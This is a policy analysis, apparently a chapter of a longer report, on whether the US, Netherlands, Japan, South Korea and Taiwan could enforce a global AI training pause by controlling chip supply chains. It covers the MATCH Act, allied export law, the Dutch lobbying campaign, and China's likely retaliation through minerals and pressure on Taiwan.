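### The United States as a holdout

If the United States refused to pause, and the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea tried to force it to, they would face a far larger stock of AI chips than China's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Together, the two figures imply that these five companies owned about 12 million H100-equivalents, not counting other American owners.

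Some of those chips are abroad, but probably not most of them. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* covers 482 known clusters and places 77.6 percent of their computing power in the United States and 10.8 percent in China. These shares are rough because the sample leaves out clusters whose location or speed is unknown. They are close to the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) estimate that the two countries together have over 90 percent of global computing power.

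American developers could perform about 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP by using all 12 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. If 9 percent of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, the stock would take more than 16 years to shrink to the size of China's. These figures are also out of date, because Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone is equal to 23 million H100s, most of which will probably go to American companies. If the four denied chips to the United States, they could at best stop its stock from growing, and could not prevent large training runs there.

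### What America needs from its allies

American chip designers depend on TSMC's factories and Korean memory. Factories in the United States also need ASML's scanners and Japanese photoresist. ORF America's *Beyond ASML* names JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo as the dominant photoresist suppliers.

American factories could replace part of what the four withheld. TSMC's first plant in Arizona began volume production in late 2024, with an originally planned capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest dies. If half of them worked and each processor used two, as Nvidia's B300 does, that capacity could supply 3.6 million processors a year, equal to about 9 million H100s. This is an upper limit, because the plant also makes phone chips and other products. But an eighth of that output would prevent a freeze by replacing the 1.1 million H100-equivalents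 that would fail each year in a stock of 12 million.

Making dies in Arizona would not be enough, though. When TSMC's plant there produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025, the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC could also withdraw its Taiwanese engineers. Intel has its own advanced packaging in New Mexico and leading-edge factories in Arizona, so it could take over some of the work, but it would need time to adapt designs meant for TSMC.

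Memory would be harder to replace. Micron is the only American maker of HBM. If its share of output matched its 18 percent share of revenue, it could supply enough memory for processors equivalent to about 4 million H100s a year at Nvidia's current rate of production. But Micron makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, whose governments could stop its exports. Its new factories in Idaho and New York will eventually reduce this dependence. Until those factories produce in volume, the four could probably limit American growth most effectively by having Korea, Taiwan and Japan refuse to ship memory.

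### What the allies need from America

ASML could not build EUV machines for long without the United States. *Challenges to Chokepoints* describes the company's ties to the country. ASML makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and its subsidiary Cymer builds their light sources in San Diego. Another subsidiary, in San Jose, develops the electron-beam tools that find defects on wafers. ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. The US government could therefore stop production of new EUV machines even if the Dutch government opposed it.

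Factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also use American etching, deposition and inspection machines, which need American parts and engineers. Chip designers rely on software from the American company Synopsys, though the Elcano Royal Institute also lists Germany's Siemens as a major supplier. The United States can also apply its export rules to companies in allied countries.

The allies depend on the United States for security as well as technology. The Taipei Times (2026) calls the United States the "primary security guarantor" of Japan and South Korea and the main security backer of Taiwan. The Netherlands relies on it through NATO. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* warns that by joining Washington's supply-chain group, countries such as the Netherlands may reduce their exposure to Beijing but face American oversight, and even coercion.

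If the United States and its allies cut off each other's supplies, the allies would probably suffer first. American companies would have to stop expanding, but they could keep using their existing chips. TSMC and the Korean memory makers would immediately lose their largest customers, and their factories would gradually run out of American parts. Taiwan would also have to consider whether the United States would still help it against China.

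*Challenges to Chokepoints* offers the best evidence on how Washington sees this balance. It reports interviews with former US and Dutch officials about the 2022 to 2024 negotiations over ASML's sales to China. None of the American officials gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back, and one interviewee found the idea of the Dutch retaliating "sort of hard to imagine". But the Dutch were acting alone, and the dispute concerned sales to China, not America's own supply of chips. A joint refusal by four countries would be a much larger threat.

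### Pooling the chokepoints

Several writers suggest that middle powers (states with some influence but far less than the United States or China) should combine their chokepoints. Most have aims other than a pause. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, wants allies to use ASML, Korean memory, Japanese equipment and other assets to bargain for access to American models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that middle powers should have enough bargaining power to avoid subordination, and that their best opportunity is in robotics and industrial AI. The research group Forethought advises middle powers to help the United States beat China and use its need for them as leverage. That leverage comes from speeding up American AI, so it would be hard to combine with a pause.

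The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed using such leverage to stop the development of superintelligence. Under their plan, middle powers would start an agreement without the United States or China. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders. If an outsider continued dangerous research, they would impose sanctions and finally full economic isolation. Members would agree on these steps in advance and take them together, so that a superpower could not single out one of them for punishment. As more states joined, staying outside would become harder, until one superpower joined and put pressure on the other.

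The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. The four suppliers have about 7 percent of world GDP and less than 3 percent of its people. Adding the rest of the European Union would meet the GDP requirement, but the members would still have less than a tenth of the world's population. India, or several other large developing countries, would probably have to join before the agreement took effect and its members could use the chokepoints.

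In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises the plan as honest about what it would take to influence American development, but considers it politically impossible because members would have no way to back out gradually and any member that defected would gain a lot. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but thinks that using it would be "economically suicidal". Governments short of money and anxious about their standing would have to risk both for a global goal. Washington could offer a defector access to the best models, which is what guywj's coalition wants, along with tariff relief or military protection.

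The plan could survive some defections. A new AI processor needs both fabrication and memory, so if either Taiwan or South Korea gave in, the other could still restrict American growth. The United States would have to win over every state that could stop production on its own. But each defection would put more pressure on the remaining states, and Taiwan, which controls the strongest chokepoint, would be most endangered by losing American protection.

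*Challenges to Chokepoints* sets three conditions for leverage, and the four clearly meet only one. The leading power must have no easy substitute for what the middle powers supply, and TSMC's factories and Korean memory will have none for at least a few years. It must also lose more from a cut-off than they do, which is doubtful when the United States can keep using 12 million H100-equivalents. Finally, the middle powers must be able to withstand escalation for as long as a freeze would have to last. That would be years, and states that rely on American troops or weapons probably could not hold out that long.

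Leicht's objection is therefore convincing as long as the American government firmly opposes a pause. It is weaker if that government is divided or close to agreeing, because the four might then have to hold out for only weeks. Leicht also expects that middle powers might try to halt AI development if the next few years go badly enough for them. Desperation would make their threat more credible, but they would still depend on the United States as much as before.

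The table compares the prospects of denial against each type of holdout, with China included for comparison.

| Holdout | No training run above the cap | Hardware freeze | Agreement to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importer using chips that American companies run | Likely, unless the host seizes the chips | Likely | Likely |
| Importer with its own large sites, such as the UAE | No at 10^24 FLOP; yes at 10^27 while the sites stay below about 400 megawatts | Likely if smuggling stays small | Plausible |
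| Importer already under sanctions, such as Russia | No at 10^24 FLOP; probably at 10^27 | Depends on smuggling | Unlikely |
| Importer that China supplies | Depends on how much China sells | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| China | Only with a cap of about 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP or more | Narrowly missed, even under a complete cut-off | Untested |
| United States, against the other four suppliers | Only with a cap of at least 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP | Possible for a few years if memory or fabrication stays cut off | Unlikely unless Washington is already close to agreeing |

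## Whether the supplier states would act together

A cut-off of China would require five governments to refuse licences at the same time and keep refusing for years. They have never attempted anything so broad. In late 2026 the United States and the Netherlands were in dispute over a much narrower measure, the MATCH Act, an American bill that would end sales of immersion lithography machines to China. The dispute is the best recent evidence of how the supplier states behave when one of them asks the others to give up trade.

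### What China would regain from each departure

Each of the five controls something that the other four cannot fully replace, so China would gain from any departure, though not equally.

| State | What it could withhold | What China would regain if it left |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AI processors, design software, Micron's memory, and machines for etching, deposition and inspection | Nearly everything, because the other four have little power to hold each other in line |
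| Netherlands | Lithography machines, their parts and their upkeep | New immersion scanners and service for over 300 existing ones, but probably not EUV, which needs American parts |
| Japan | Photoresist, coater tracks, etchers for stacked memory | The supplies its factories would run out of first |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Memory for training processors, worth most before about 2028 |
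| Taiwan | Fabrication of advanced processors | The best factories for its own chip designs |

If Taiwan left the group, it would do the most damage in the shortest time. If TSMC gave Chinese designers a tenth of its wafers for two months, they would get about 260,000 wafers. SMIC might devote 180,000 to AI in a whole year, and a smaller share of its dies work. If the Netherlands left, China would benefit mainly from having its scanners maintained, since it already has more of them than it needs to make its AI processors.

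### What allied law can restrict

The United States can restrict exports by product, buyer, purpose and service, and can apply many of its rules abroad. Its allies have fewer powers. CSIS compared their laws in early 2025 and found that all of them can at least put a product on a national list and require a licence to export it.

The supplier states would have to impose controls nationally, because the international system is too slow. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, adds a product only if every member, including Russia, agrees. An addition can take three years even when nobody objects, and the founding document rules out controls directed against any one state.

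In June 2023 the Dutch government required export licences for chipmaking machines under Article 9 of the EU's export regulation, which lets a member state restrict unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. That year Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its list under a foreign trade law from 1949. Neither government needed a new law. "Public security" would probably also cover a pause if a government was convinced that large training runs endanger the public.

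Allied controls on named buyers are weaker. The EU and its members have no equivalent of the American Entity List, so to block a named company they must use sanctions, which normally need the consent of all 27 governments. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can restrict named buyers, but Japan's list covers only those involved in weapons of mass destruction or certain military work. At the time of the CSIS paper, no ally had publicly placed such restrictions on Chinese AI and chip companies.

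Services are even harder to restrict, because the allies' export-control laws cover them only when they contribute to weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 the American government stretched that category to include help with advanced chipmaking in China, but the allies did not follow. A Dutch licence requirement for spare parts can stop much of the same work, but it does not cover an engineer's advice. South Korea and Taiwan can restrict some services under other laws. South Korea has repeatedly used an industrial secrets act to stop companies from transferring technology to China, and Taiwan limits what its citizens and firms may do for the Chinese chip industry.

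No ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule either. Japan's lack of such a rule mattered in 2019, when it began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. A toolmaker with factories in several countries could respond to a pause in the same way unless all of those countries had joined.

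Even willing allies can take months to put controls into force. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans for export controls in March 2023, but Japan did not enforce them until July and the Netherlands until September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July of that year, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of the machines came from those two countries. CSIS concludes that the gap between American and allied controls is due partly to missing legal powers and partly to limited enforcement and governments' reluctance to act.

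### What the suppliers earn in China

ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its net sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent (about €9.5 billion) in 2025, according to Zhang (2026) in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. IO+ reports 33 percent for 2025, probably because it counts only machine sales, not maintenance. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

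ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has estimated that a full ban on servicing would cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent, IO+ reports. The lost revenue would be nearly three quarters of what ASML expects from China this year, so the estimate probably includes lost machine sales as well as servicing. Based on 2025 revenue, ASML would lose just under €5 billion a year.

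Other toolmakers have more to lose than ASML, because Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan both earn a larger share of their revenue in China. A House committee found that Chinese state-owned companies bought $26.2 billion of equipment from five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers in 2024, up from $9.5 billion in 2022. These sales also help pay for the research that keeps the suppliers ahead of Chinese competitors.

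Existing controls have already ended much of the legal trade with China in AI chips and high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and Korean companies have been unable to sell advanced high-bandwidth memory to China since the end of 2024. But Samsung and SK Hynix still have large memory factories in China that depend on imported machines and parts, so the South Korean government would have to worry about those factories as well as exports.

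### The MATCH Act

Members of the House introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill on 13 April.

FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, describes a bill whose supporters want to close the gap between American and allied rules. The bill gives the governments of allied toolmakers 150 days to match American restrictions. If those governments don't, it extends American jurisdiction to the toolmakers' tools. Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, complains that American companies are losing Chinese sales to allied competitors.

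The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would bar exports to China of all immersion DUV machines and of the tools that etch and fill the vertical copper connections in stacked memory. These tools include Tokyo Electron's etchers, which American controls have so far left out. The ban would also cover other equipment that no hostile country could make in comparable quality and in volumes that met 75 percent of hostile countries' demand.

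Another part of the bill covers every Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, and every site belonging to Huawei, Hua Hong, SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or any Chinese toolmaker. Suppliers could not send these sites anything covered by American rules, so China's new scanner company would also lose its Japanese parts. The American government would refuse licences to service machines there, and servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates, training and sharing good maintenance practice.

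The bill's countrywide ban would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China. This makes the bill easier for South Korea to accept, because its companies' memory plants there would be exempt.

Within 150 days of enactment, American officials must certify whether each allied supplier state has adopted equivalent controls. If one hasn't, they must also certify that diplomacy is exhausted and that further delay would materially harm American security. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking concrete steps and the officials have acted to prevent stockpiling. If an ally has not complied by the deadline, the Commerce Department must impose the controls itself.

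It would do so mainly through the foreign direct product rule. The bill covers foreign products that have any American content or contain a chip presumably made using American technology. CSIS notes that effectively every chip meets that second condition, so the bill covers almost any modern machine. The department could also restrict what allied companies do with essential American components, such as the light sources in ASML's machines.

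The committee's version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies 240 days (the eight months mentioned in some press reports), plus up to 60 more, to match the controls. It is slower but more automatic, because the controls follow unless all the allied suppliers have matched them, and officials need not show that diplomacy has failed. Servicing would need a licence, but officials would not be required to refuse one. The law would expire after five years.

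Both versions of the bill would let Washington lift its controls on an ally that adopts its own, and would require Washington to reimpose them if the ally later weakens its controls. Under the House version, granting licences too freely counts as weakening them. A pause would need a similar provision, since a member could keep its rules on paper while quietly approving sales. But the bill covers only chipmaking machines and the factories that use them, so it would not by itself oblige Taiwan to turn away Chinese chip designs.

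### From committee to the defence bill

The MATCH Act made little progress for months. Its sponsors then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. On 12 November the chairmen of three House committees jointly called for this. Support grew after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China, as reported in The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

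Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve including the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips in a combined text. Congress had yet to publish that text or vote on it. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the servicing provision had become milder, requiring ASML to get American permission to maintain restricted machines rather than banning the work outright. This resembles the House version. Whoever grants the licences would decide whether ASML could maintain China's scanners, and a president could tighten or relax the policy without going back to Congress.

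If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the Senate's deadline would fall at the end of May 2027 and the House's at the end of August. Extensions would move those dates to late August and late October. China could buy until the deadline, except where the governments acted sooner to stop it.

Some opponents of the bill want strong controls but object to fixing them in law. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, published by Amuse on X, a partisan newsletter that favours presidential discretion, describes a hypothetical Dutch offer to stop servicing the most capable scanners at several advanced Chinese factories at once, in return for continued licences for older ones. The president might prefer this offer to a wider ban months later, but could accept it only if it passed the bill's test of equivalence. In October, three American industry groups also warned Senate leaders that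 technical definitions written into law go out of date.

Allies would find it hard to trust controls that a president could trade away. In 2025 President Trump suspended for a year a rule extending the restrictions on certain Chinese companies to their affiliates, and Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths in return. A statute would make such deals harder, but it would also make it harder to offer each ally the particular terms that would persuade it to join a pause.

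### The Dutch campaign

Dutch ministers had been lobbying against the bill since the spring. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reports that they visited Washington in June for the second time in a short period, and that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, seemed mainly irritated afterwards. The campaign became public in November, as the defence bill approached.

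The main Dutch argument is that each country is responsible for its own security and export policy. A foreign ministry spokesperson made this argument and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters that his government was focused on making sure the bill did not pass. He was in Beijing at the time, where he and his Chinese counterpart issued a joint declaration endorsing further talks on export controls and chips.

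Other European officials also objected. On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". At a meeting in Paris two days later, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", and President Macron said Europe must show solidarity with a member under economic pressure. These statements appear in *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, published by Global Times. The newspaper is Chinese state media and has an interest in stressing the rift, but it takes most of the quotations from Reuters and Bloomberg. The French trade minister told Bloomberg that all EU instruments remained available, though Paris would not "react impulsively".

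Germany objected too. UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов назвал законопроект США о чипах крайне неосторожным*, a Russian-language summary of a Politico report, reports that the rules could reach ASML's German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf, and that European officials feared they would not get their case to Congress before the final vote. Jetten planned to write to Congress and to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the bill passes anyway, Sjoerdsma intends to ask the administration not to enforce it.

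Yet the Netherlands has accepted several earlier restrictions, though it made the final decision itself each time. In 2019 it let the licence for an EUV machine bound for China lapse after American officials showed the Dutch government an intelligence assessment. Its licence rules for immersion machines also followed American pressure, and in September 2024 it took over the licensing of two models that Washington had begun to control.

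This record suggests that the Dutch government would agree to a lot if it could decide for itself. But it has objections besides sovereignty. The bill would end sales that it has chosen to keep licensing, and Dutch officials share ASML's view that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank quoted by Freedom Bunker, points to a deeper disagreement. The bill needs allies who see the same danger, and Europe's main security problem is Russia. American policy towards Moscow has made Europeans less willing to do Washington favours over China.

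### Machines and chips

European critics also complain that Washington applies a double standard by asking ASML to stop selling machines while letting Nvidia sell processors. "It's not right, it doesn't make any sense," said Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament.

American policy on chip sales has changed direction several times. In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then sold China slightly slower ones, and in October 2023 the government banned many of those too. In late 2025 a bill to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips failed after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Weeks later the Trump administration cleared the H200 for sale to China in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue, though Beijing has let in few of them.

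Both companies defend their sales to China by arguing that shutting them out would help their Chinese competitors. Huang says that keeping Nvidia out would give Huawei a protected market in which to grow, and Dassen says that keeping ASML out would push Chinese toolmakers to develop faster. Washington has acted on this argument for Nvidia's chips, but the MATCH Act would go against it for ASML's scanners.

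There is a reasonable case for treating chips and chipmaking machines differently. A processor adds a fixed amount of computing power and wears out, while a lithography scanner can print thousands of AI processors every year for as long as it runs. Buying chips also keeps a country dependent on the seller, whereas buying machines makes it less dependent. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep China behind over the long run. It makes much less sense for a pause, because the 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong could perform almost 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

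The bills accompanying the MATCH Act would reduce the inconsistency but not remove it. For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation newer than the H200. It would also let Congress stop licences, much as it can stop arms sales. Nvidia's industry group had called the tracking that the Chip Security Act would require untested and possibly infeasible, but in the week after Huang's testimony, Nvidia said it would require foreign cloud customers other than the largest firms to use its own location-tracking software.

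### Pax Silica

The supplier states have a common forum in Pax Silica, though Taiwan is only a guest there. The first signatories adopted the group's declaration in December 2025. It is a political statement, not a treaty. Signatories share the aims of securing supply chains for AI, reducing dependence on unreliable suppliers and protecting sensitive technology. Each state still makes its own decisions on export licences, and the declaration gives nobody the power to penalise a state that keeps selling.

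The Dutch campaign shows that membership in Pax Silica does little to ensure support for tighter controls on the chip supply chain. The Netherlands could take part in the group, which is meant to protect that supply chain, and still lobby against such controls in Washington and Beijing. Pax Silica might still be a convenient place to negotiate a cut-off, since officials from most of the necessary states already meet there. Taiwan would need a way to make commitments without full membership, and as a guest it would have less reason to feel bound by what the others agree.

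### What a pause would ask of members

Existing controls benefit the states that impose them, or at least the United States, because American developers can keep training while Chinese ones struggle to get chips. Under a pause, members would also have to stop their own largest training runs and admit inspectors to their own data centres. The United States could not compel this through its foreign direct product rule, which can stop a Dutch company from shipping a machine but can't make the Dutch government supervise a data centre.

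The commercial loss could also be much greater than under the MATCH Act. China provides about a fifth of ASML's sales, and much of the rest depends directly or indirectly on demand for AI chips elsewhere. The fall in that demand would depend on the pause's terms. A pause that limited only training would still let companies buy chips to run existing models, under inspection. A stricter pause that stopped new data centres would take away the suppliers' best customers, leaving China as the largest buyer.

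On the other hand, a pause would address several of the allies' complaints. The Netherlands would no longer be giving up sales so that American companies could extend their lead, because those companies would have stopped too. The United States would make the largest sacrifice, since it has most of the frontier developers and most of the chips. That sacrifice would show good faith, but it would be hard to reconcile with selling H200s to China.

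Fear of AI could also unite governments that disagree about China. The MATCH Act rests on the claim that advanced computing strengthens China's armed forces, a concern that matters less to a European government worried about Russia. A danger from AI itself would threaten the Netherlands and South Korea as much as the United States, whichever country trained the model. A government that believed in this danger would have its own reason to refuse licences and would not need an American deadline to make it act.

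Belief alone might not be enough, since each member would be tempted to let the others bear the cost. A government weighing whether to stay would compare

trade lost by staying with (chance that the pause fails if it leaves) × (value of the pause to it)

Suppose that refusing to sell to China costs the Netherlands €5 billion a year, and that a Dutch departure from the coalition would raise the chance that the pause fails by 20 percentage points. Staying is then worthwhile if the Dutch value the pause at more than €25 billion a year, about 2 percent of their national income. A government that took the danger seriously would easily value it that highly. Because the coalition would have only five members, each controlling a chokepoint, none could assume that its departure would make no difference.

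Members have less reason to stay in the pause as China becomes able to replace what they withhold. If Chinese scanners were good enough that a Dutch departure changed the pause's odds of success by only 5 percentage points, the pause would have to be worth €100 billion a year to the Netherlands to justify staying. South Korea might be in a similar position by 2030, when Chinese factories could be making most of the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei needs. The members whose products China could most easily replace would then have the least reason to stay, just as exports to China became a larger part of what they could still earn.

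China's own progress would test the motive further. A cut-off would slow Chinese developers, but they would probably catch up with the paused frontier fairly quickly and then pass it. Governments that had joined out of fear of AI would then see the one state that had refused to stop holding the most advanced AI. Some would want tighter controls, while others would want to resume training. Taiwan fears a Chinese attack more than most governments fear AI, so it would have particular reason to ask whether American restraint still protected it.

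A serious accident could hold the members together for a time, especially if it crossed borders and nobody could blame it on a single country. But the controls would have to stay in place after the alarm had faded. The House version of the MATCH Act would lapse after five years unless Congress renewed it, and even with the complete cut-off, China would still have about 3.6 million H100-equivalents by then. The members would have to decide whether to renew controls that had cost them five years of sales while China was still training AI models.

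## How a holdout would respond: retaliation, self-reliance or agreement

While five governments argued over renewing their controls, China could withhold goods that the coalition needs, build replacements for what it had lost, or negotiate. In recent years it has done all three at once.

### What China could withhold

China has the most leverage in minerals because it both mines and refines them. Rare earths are metals used in the powerful permanent magnets that manufacturers need for electric motors, missiles and the moving stages of lithography machines. The table uses International Energy Agency figures for rare earths, from The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), and US Geological Survey estimates for other minerals, from The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The last two rows show Bernstein's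 estimates of the memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in China, from Liu's *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (2025).

| Product | Share of world supply from China |
|---|---|
| Gallium, low-purity | 99 percent |
| Magnet rare earths, refined | 91 percent |
| Natural graphite | about 80 percent |
| Magnet rare earths, mined | 60 percent |
| Antimony, mined | 36 percent |
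| NAND (storage chips) from Korean-owned plants | 15 percent |
| DRAM (working memory) from Korean-owned plants | 10 percent |

Either side could disrupt the Korean-owned memory plants in China. SK Hynix makes about 35 percent of its DRAM and 37 percent of its NAND in China, and Samsung makes 30 percent of its NAND there, so Beijing could hurt both companies by stopping exports or seizing the plants. But a strict cut-off of machines and parts would gradually disable the plants even if Beijing did nothing. If the coalition exempted them, modern DRAM lines would keep running in China, with a share of world DRAM about the same as CXMT's share by revenue. After a seizure, Beijing could try to convert the plants to high-bandwidth memory, though it would need the same scarce tools that CXMT needs.

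China also makes many of the older chips in cars and appliances, and packages many more for foreign companies.

### The rare-earth controls of 2025

China has retaliated quickly before. The United States announced its ban on high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024, and China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. By the end of May a shortage of magnets had closed a Ford plant in Chicago for a week.

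In October 2025 Beijing went much further. Its new rule covered Chinese rare earths and any technology in which they made up at least 0.1 percent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). The rule would have given Beijing a say over goods made in other countries, as the foreign direct product rule does for Washington. Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software to China.

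Three weeks after the announcement, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea. *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on US chip companies* (Lowenkron, 2025) lists the terms. China suspended the October controls for a year and promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. The United States suspended its new restrictions on the affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies, halved one tariff to 10 percent and dropped the tariff it had threatened.

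Beijing won these concessions before most of the October rule had taken effect, so the threat of it was enough, at least after the shortages in the spring. But the United States reversed only its recent measures. It kept the older controls on chips and machines, and Trump still refused to sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A coalition that considered a pause vital would probably concede less than Washington did over a month-old rule.

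The coalition would still suffer first, because a carmaker without magnets stops within weeks, while an AI developer without new chips can train on its old ones for years. The coalition would therefore need large stocks of minerals before it began, since replacing Chinese suppliers after a cut-off would take too long. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites research finding that American firms affected by the 2018 and 2019 tariffs took three years on average to find a new supplier elsewhere in Asia. Building new refineries would probably take longer.

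### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics, belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech. About 70 percent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Independent's *Dutch court hears arguments in Nexperia mismanagement case* reports that the Dutch government took control of the company at the end of September 2025, fearing that its Chinese chief executive would transfer its technology. In October Beijing blocked exports from the plant, and carmakers including Honda had to stop making some models. Beijing lifted the block after the Busan meeting, and in November the Dutch government gave up its control as a "show of goodwill".

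Beijing changed Dutch policy within about two months by withholding some of the cheapest chips in a car. It did not get Nexperia back, because a Dutch court had separately transferred Wingtech's shares to a lawyer and the Dutch government could not overrule the court. In July 2026 the two governments were still urging the companies to negotiate, according to *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (Wang, 2026). *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (China Daily, 2026) reports that a Chinese court then froze $318 million of assets belonging to Nexperia and a Dutch equipment maker.

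The difference between the government and the court matters for a pause because retaliation works best on officials who can reverse a measure at once. If the supplier states wrote their controls into law, Beijing would find it harder to bargain them away.

### A truce that ends in January

The truce now continues for only weeks at a time. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). On 24 November it extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) adds that China still requires ordinary licences and bans exports to American military users. China can therefore slow shipments without formally ending the truce. American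 officials have complained that it already does so with rare-earth magnets.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington adopts no new technology restrictions and China keeps supplying minerals. The American rule of 16 November on rented chips strained that bargain and threatens a large source of China's computing power. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, yet a week later it extended its suspension of mineral export controls. On 25 November Washington announced plans for further tariffs, including a 20 percent tariff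 on China.

Beijing may be saving its leverage over minerals in case it faces harsher restrictions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and by late January Beijing may also know whether Congress has passed the MATCH Act. A complete cut-off would leave it little reason to hold back. Meanwhile, the United States and its partners are trying to find other sources of minerals, and in November Trump promoted mineral deals with India, Australia and Japan.

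### Pressure on Taiwan

Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything "other than maybe Taiwan". Beijing would have both grievances if Taiwan joined the coalition and refused Chinese chip orders.

China could put pressure on Taiwan without invading it. It could ban Taiwanese goods, arrest Taiwanese businesspeople on the mainland, or have its coastguard stop ships for inspection. Taiwan imports more than 90% of its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so even modest delays to tankers could force factories to cut production.

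Some analysts think China's need for Taiwanese chips gives it a reason not to attack Taiwan. A cut-off that covered every Chinese chip design would weaken that reason. China still could not keep TSMC's factories running for long if it seized them, because they need foreign parts and engineers, and ASML can disable its EUV machines remotely. But it might be more willing to see production stop. The coalition would need new AI processors less during a pause than it does now, though it would still need TSMC's chips for phones, servers and cars.

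Nobody can reliably estimate how likely any of this is. The coalition could reduce the risk to Taiwan by letting TSMC keep making phone chips and other ordinary products for Chinese customers. That would free some of SMIC's wafers for AI processors, but this may be worth accepting to keep Taiwan safer and in the coalition.

### Whether denial speeds up self-reliance

ASML, Nvidia and the Dutch government all argue that refusing to sell to China makes it build its own products sooner. This is plausible because a factory that can buy machines from ASML or Lam Research has little reason to risk its wafers on an untested Chinese one, so the Chinese toolmaker doesn't learn what is wrong with its machine. A ban on the foreign machines gives the toolmaker customers to learn from.

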